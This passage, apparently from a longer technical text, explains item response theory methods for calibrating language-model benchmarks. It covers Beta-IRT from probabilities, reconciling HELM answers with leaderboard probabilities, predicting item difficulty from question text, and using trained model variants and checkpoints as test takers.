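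Truong, Tu and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic. In *Item Response Scaling Laws*, they argue that language model evaluators can use probabilities where human testers would recruit more people. Their method, Beta-IRT, assumes that recorded probabilities follow a beta distribution around the response model's prediction. In a simulation with 100 items, it recovered 1PL difficulties to within 0.05 logits from two test takers. They concluded that it needs 30 to 60 times fewer test takers than calibration on single answers.

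However, the simulated probabilities differed from the true curve by a standard deviation of only 0.01. If two real models deviated by one logit each, the error would be about 0.7 logits, even with perfectly measured probabilities. The simulation shows that probabilities nearly eliminate response noise, but the simulated models differ only in ability.

The paper also tests the method on real data from 12 language models and 120 questions. In each of 100 random splits, the questions were calibrated on eight models, and the other four made 50 attempts at each question. Beta-IRT then predicted the chance of at least one success in many attempts more accurately than a calculation from the raw pass rates did, for nearly every combination of model and benchmark. Borrowing information from other models helps here because a model that fails 50 times may still succeed in the next thousand attempts,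 while its raw pass rate of zero implies that it never will.

### When answers and probabilities disagree

Takayama and Shimizu applied their criterion to 6,544 entries with MMLU results. Of these, 6,465 had only probabilities from Hugging Face's leaderboard, 57 had only right-or-wrong answers from HELM, and 22 had both. Combining the sources put some closed models, such as GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Sonnet, on the same scale as thousands of open ones.

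The assumption of a shared mean fails in these data. It would hold if HELM had sampled each answer from the probabilities the leaderboard recorded. HELM instead uses a temperature of zero, so a model always gives its most probable answer. A model that assigns 0.4 to the correct option and 0.2 to each of the other three has a recorded probability of 0.4 but passes every time.

For the 22 models with both records, HELM's answers tended to give higher ability estimates than the leaderboard's probabilities. When Takayama and Shimizu instead scored each model's most probable option as right or wrong, the average accuracy came much closer to HELM's. Differences in both directions remained for individual models and subjects, and the two sources also used different prompts.

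The mismatch affects discrimination too. Suppose weaker models give the correct option a probability of 0.2 and stronger ones give it 0.5. At a temperature of zero, the same change can turn a guaranteed failure into a guaranteed pass, which makes the item look much more discriminating when measured by answers than by probabilities. Models that reason before answering break the assumption in another way, because the probability they would give an option right after the question may differ from their chance of choosing it after reasoning.

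Combining the records also made the ability estimates less precise than they were with probabilities alone. With the item parameters held fixed, the typical standard error for the overlapping models was 0.126 from probabilities, 0.502 from HELM's answers and 0.175 from both. Including the uncertainty in the item parameters raised the last figure to 0.239. None of these figures includes the shift between the two evaluation protocols.

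The probabilities also followed a pattern by model family. When Takayama and Shimizu plotted ability against the average probability the models gave the correct option in high school government and politics, the models fell along several curved branches instead of one. Models derived from Mistral made up most of the upper branch.

The branches nearly merged when each item was weighted by its discrimination, but this doesn't mean that the family difference had disappeared. The fit itself forces this result. For a model with only probabilities, setting the derivative of L with respect to ability to zero gives

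$$\sum_i a_i q_{mi} = \sum_i a_i \mu_{mi}$$

where q is the recorded probability. If two such models have answered the same items and have the same estimated ability, their weighted averages must therefore be the same. Their unweighted averages can still differ if one model does relatively better on items with low discrimination.

Some of this difference may be due to confidence. Fine-tuning can make a family's probabilities more extreme without changing which options it ranks first. If so, recording probabilities would reveal another similarity among related models that right-or-wrong answers would not.

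### Predicting difficulty from the question

An evaluator can also use a benchmark's many items to look for patterns in which questions are hard. Truong and colleagues (2025) used the language model Llama-3-8B to convert each question into an embedding, a list of 4,096 numbers that represents its content. They then fitted a linear formula directly to the evaluated models' responses, once for each of 22 datasets and once for all of them together. The formula turns a question's embedding into a difficulty, even if no model has answered the question.

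The measure of accuracy was the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen correct response has a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5. The ordinary 1PL averaged 0.85 on the responses used for fitting and 0.83 on withheld responses. Difficulties predicted from text gave an AUC close to that of ordinary calibration across the datasets, even for withheld questions. This is good evidence that the predictions are useful, but AUC depends only on the order of the predicted probabilities, so it does not measure the error in the predicted difficulties in logits.

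Truong and colleagues also trained a language model to write questions of a requested difficulty. For each target difficulty, they generated 64 candidates and kept the one whose difficulty, as predicted from its text, was closest. The predicted difficulty of the kept questions differed from the target by only 0.12 to 0.15 on average. This shows that the search worked, but not that the questions are as hard as intended, because their difficulty was not estimated from responses.

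Predictions from text may not transfer to other benchmarks. Shang, Tang and He (2026), in *LLM Evaluation on Unseen Questions*, used 11 of the same datasets and let questions differ in several dimensions instead of difficulty alone. They trained on one dataset and measured how well the predictions ranked another dataset's questions for each language model. The ranking was good within a dataset, but across datasets the AUC was mostly close to 0.5. These AUCs are 90th percentiles across language models, so about nine in ten models scored no higher.

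The same predictions were better at ranking language models on a given question from another dataset. This task is easier because knowing the models' general abilities is enough to do it reasonably well. To predict item difficulties, an evaluator should train the predictor on questions from the same benchmark.

Human testing provides a more detailed test. Sharpnack and Lo (2026), in *Learning Item Embeddings and Hyperparameters for IRT Calibration via Monte Carlo EM*, studied two kinds of vocabulary item from the Duolingo English Test's practice version. Their method alternates between two steps:

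1. Draw a plausible ability for each test taker, given the responses and the current item parameters.
2. Adjust a small neural network that turns an item's features into a difficulty and a discrimination, so that it better predicts the responses at those abilities.

They withheld a fifth of the items and predicted the responses to them from features alone. The table gives the average prediction loss per response. The last column comes from training runs that failed and gave every item the same parameters, which makes them a convenient baseline:

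| Item type | Items | Loss with item features | Loss with identical parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete a word in a sentence | 585 | 0.431 | 0.482 |
| Decide whether a word is real | 3,326 | 0.506 | 0.521 |

For the sentence items, Sharpnack and Lo used 15 simple features, such as a word's length and how common it is. Adding embeddings from the language model BERT raised the loss to 0.478, which is hardly better than ignoring the differences between items. Using embeddings alone gave a loss of 0.539. Sharpnack and Lo attribute the higher losses to overfitting, because they had only 468 training items. Truong and colleagues' smallest dataset had 565 questions, so a separate formula with 4,096 inputs could easily overfit there too.

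### A prediction as a prior mean

An evaluator who has some responses does not have to choose between them and the text. Sharpnack and Lo plan to feed their learned features into the calibration software that Nydick, Liao and Lockwood (2026) describe in *A Scalable Parametric Item Calibration Engine (SPICE) for Explanatory IRT*. It is a Bayesian program for sparse data that lets item features explain part of the item parameters. For difficulty, the idea amounts to the prior

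$$b_i \sim N\big(f(x_i),\, s^2\big)$$

where f(x) is the difficulty predicted from the item's features x, and s is the typical error of such predictions. The prior then pulls a poorly determined estimate towards the difficulty of similar questions instead of the average of all questions.

For an item well matched to the models' abilities, predicting its difficulty from its text with an error of s logits gives about as much information as one response from each of 4/s² independent models. That is four models if s is 1 and 16 if s is 0.5. The evaluator should estimate s on withheld items, because too small a value would give the prediction too much weight relative to the responses.

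The gain is largest for items that no model solves. Suppose 13 models of ability 0 all fail an item, and s is 1. The most probable difficulty is then 2.2 if the difficulty predicted from the text is 1, and 3.4 if the predicted difficulty is 3. The difference comes entirely from the text, because the responses are the same in both cases.

Predicting difficulty from question text can also correct some family item effects. If one family has memorised a single question, that will hardly affect a formula fitted to thousands of questions, so the prior will pull the question's estimated difficulty back towards a more typical value. But if the family does unusually well on all chemistry questions, the formula will underestimate the difficulty of chemistry questions, including new ones.

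### Manufactured test takers

Researchers can also enlarge a cohort by training models for the purpose. Lalor, Wu and Yu (2019), in *Learning Latent Parameters without Human Response Patterns*, called such a group an artificial crowd. They trained 1,000 small LSTMs, an older type of neural network, to judge how two sentences relate logically, and another 1,000 to judge whether film reviews are positive. To vary the networks' abilities, they trained each one on a random subset of the data and deliberately mislabeled some of it.

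Lalor and colleagues compared the resulting difficulties with those from 1,000 people who had answered the same items. The rank correlation was 0.41 for the sentence pairs and 0.33 for the reviews. With a more complex type of network, it rose to 0.50 and 0.39. When they split the people into two halves, the difficulties from each half correlated at about 0.99.

With 1,000 test takers in each group, random error can explain little of the gap between 0.41 and 0.99. Different items are hard for the networks and for people, so training another thousand LSTMs would only measure the difficulty for LSTMs more precisely. Even so, Lalor and colleagues used the LSTM difficulties to choose training data for new networks, which reached very good accuracy with less than a quarter of the data.

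Variants can become less alike without becoming more informative. In the version of the method described in *A Psychology-based Unified Dynamic Framework for Curriculum Learning* (2024), each variant is trained on a sample of the same examples it answers. Whether it passes an item therefore depends partly on whether it saw that item in training, and with which label. These random differences lower the correlation between variants and average out over many variants, but they don't remove the errors that all the variants share.

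Newer models have the same problem. Yang and Chen's 20 fine-tuned versions of one Qwen model had a correlation with each other of about 0.29, even after what they shared with an unrelated model was removed. By the formula for the effective number of models, those 20 versions are equivalent to about three independent models, and a thousand would be equivalent to only 3.4.

Checkpoints that developers already save during training can also serve as test takers. *Item Response Scaling Laws* uses 6,612 checkpoints of models with 4 million to 1 billion parameters, trained on 25 data mixtures. It calibrated the items of ten benchmarks on checkpoints from five mixtures. It then gave checkpoints from the other 20 mixtures only 50 questions per benchmark and predicted which mixtures would work best at the largest size. When it used probabilities, the method matched or beat the usual extrapolation from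 small models on seven benchmarks but found no predictive trend on the other three.

Shared ancestry does little harm in that setting, since the models being scored come from the same series of training runs as the calibration models. It matters much more when the evaluator wants to score other developers' models. Fine-tuned versions of a strong open model are capable enough to provide evidence about hard items, but they share most of their errors. Models trained separately from scratch can differ more, but an evaluator can usually afford to train only small ones, which fail the hard items and so provide little evidence of how hard those items are.
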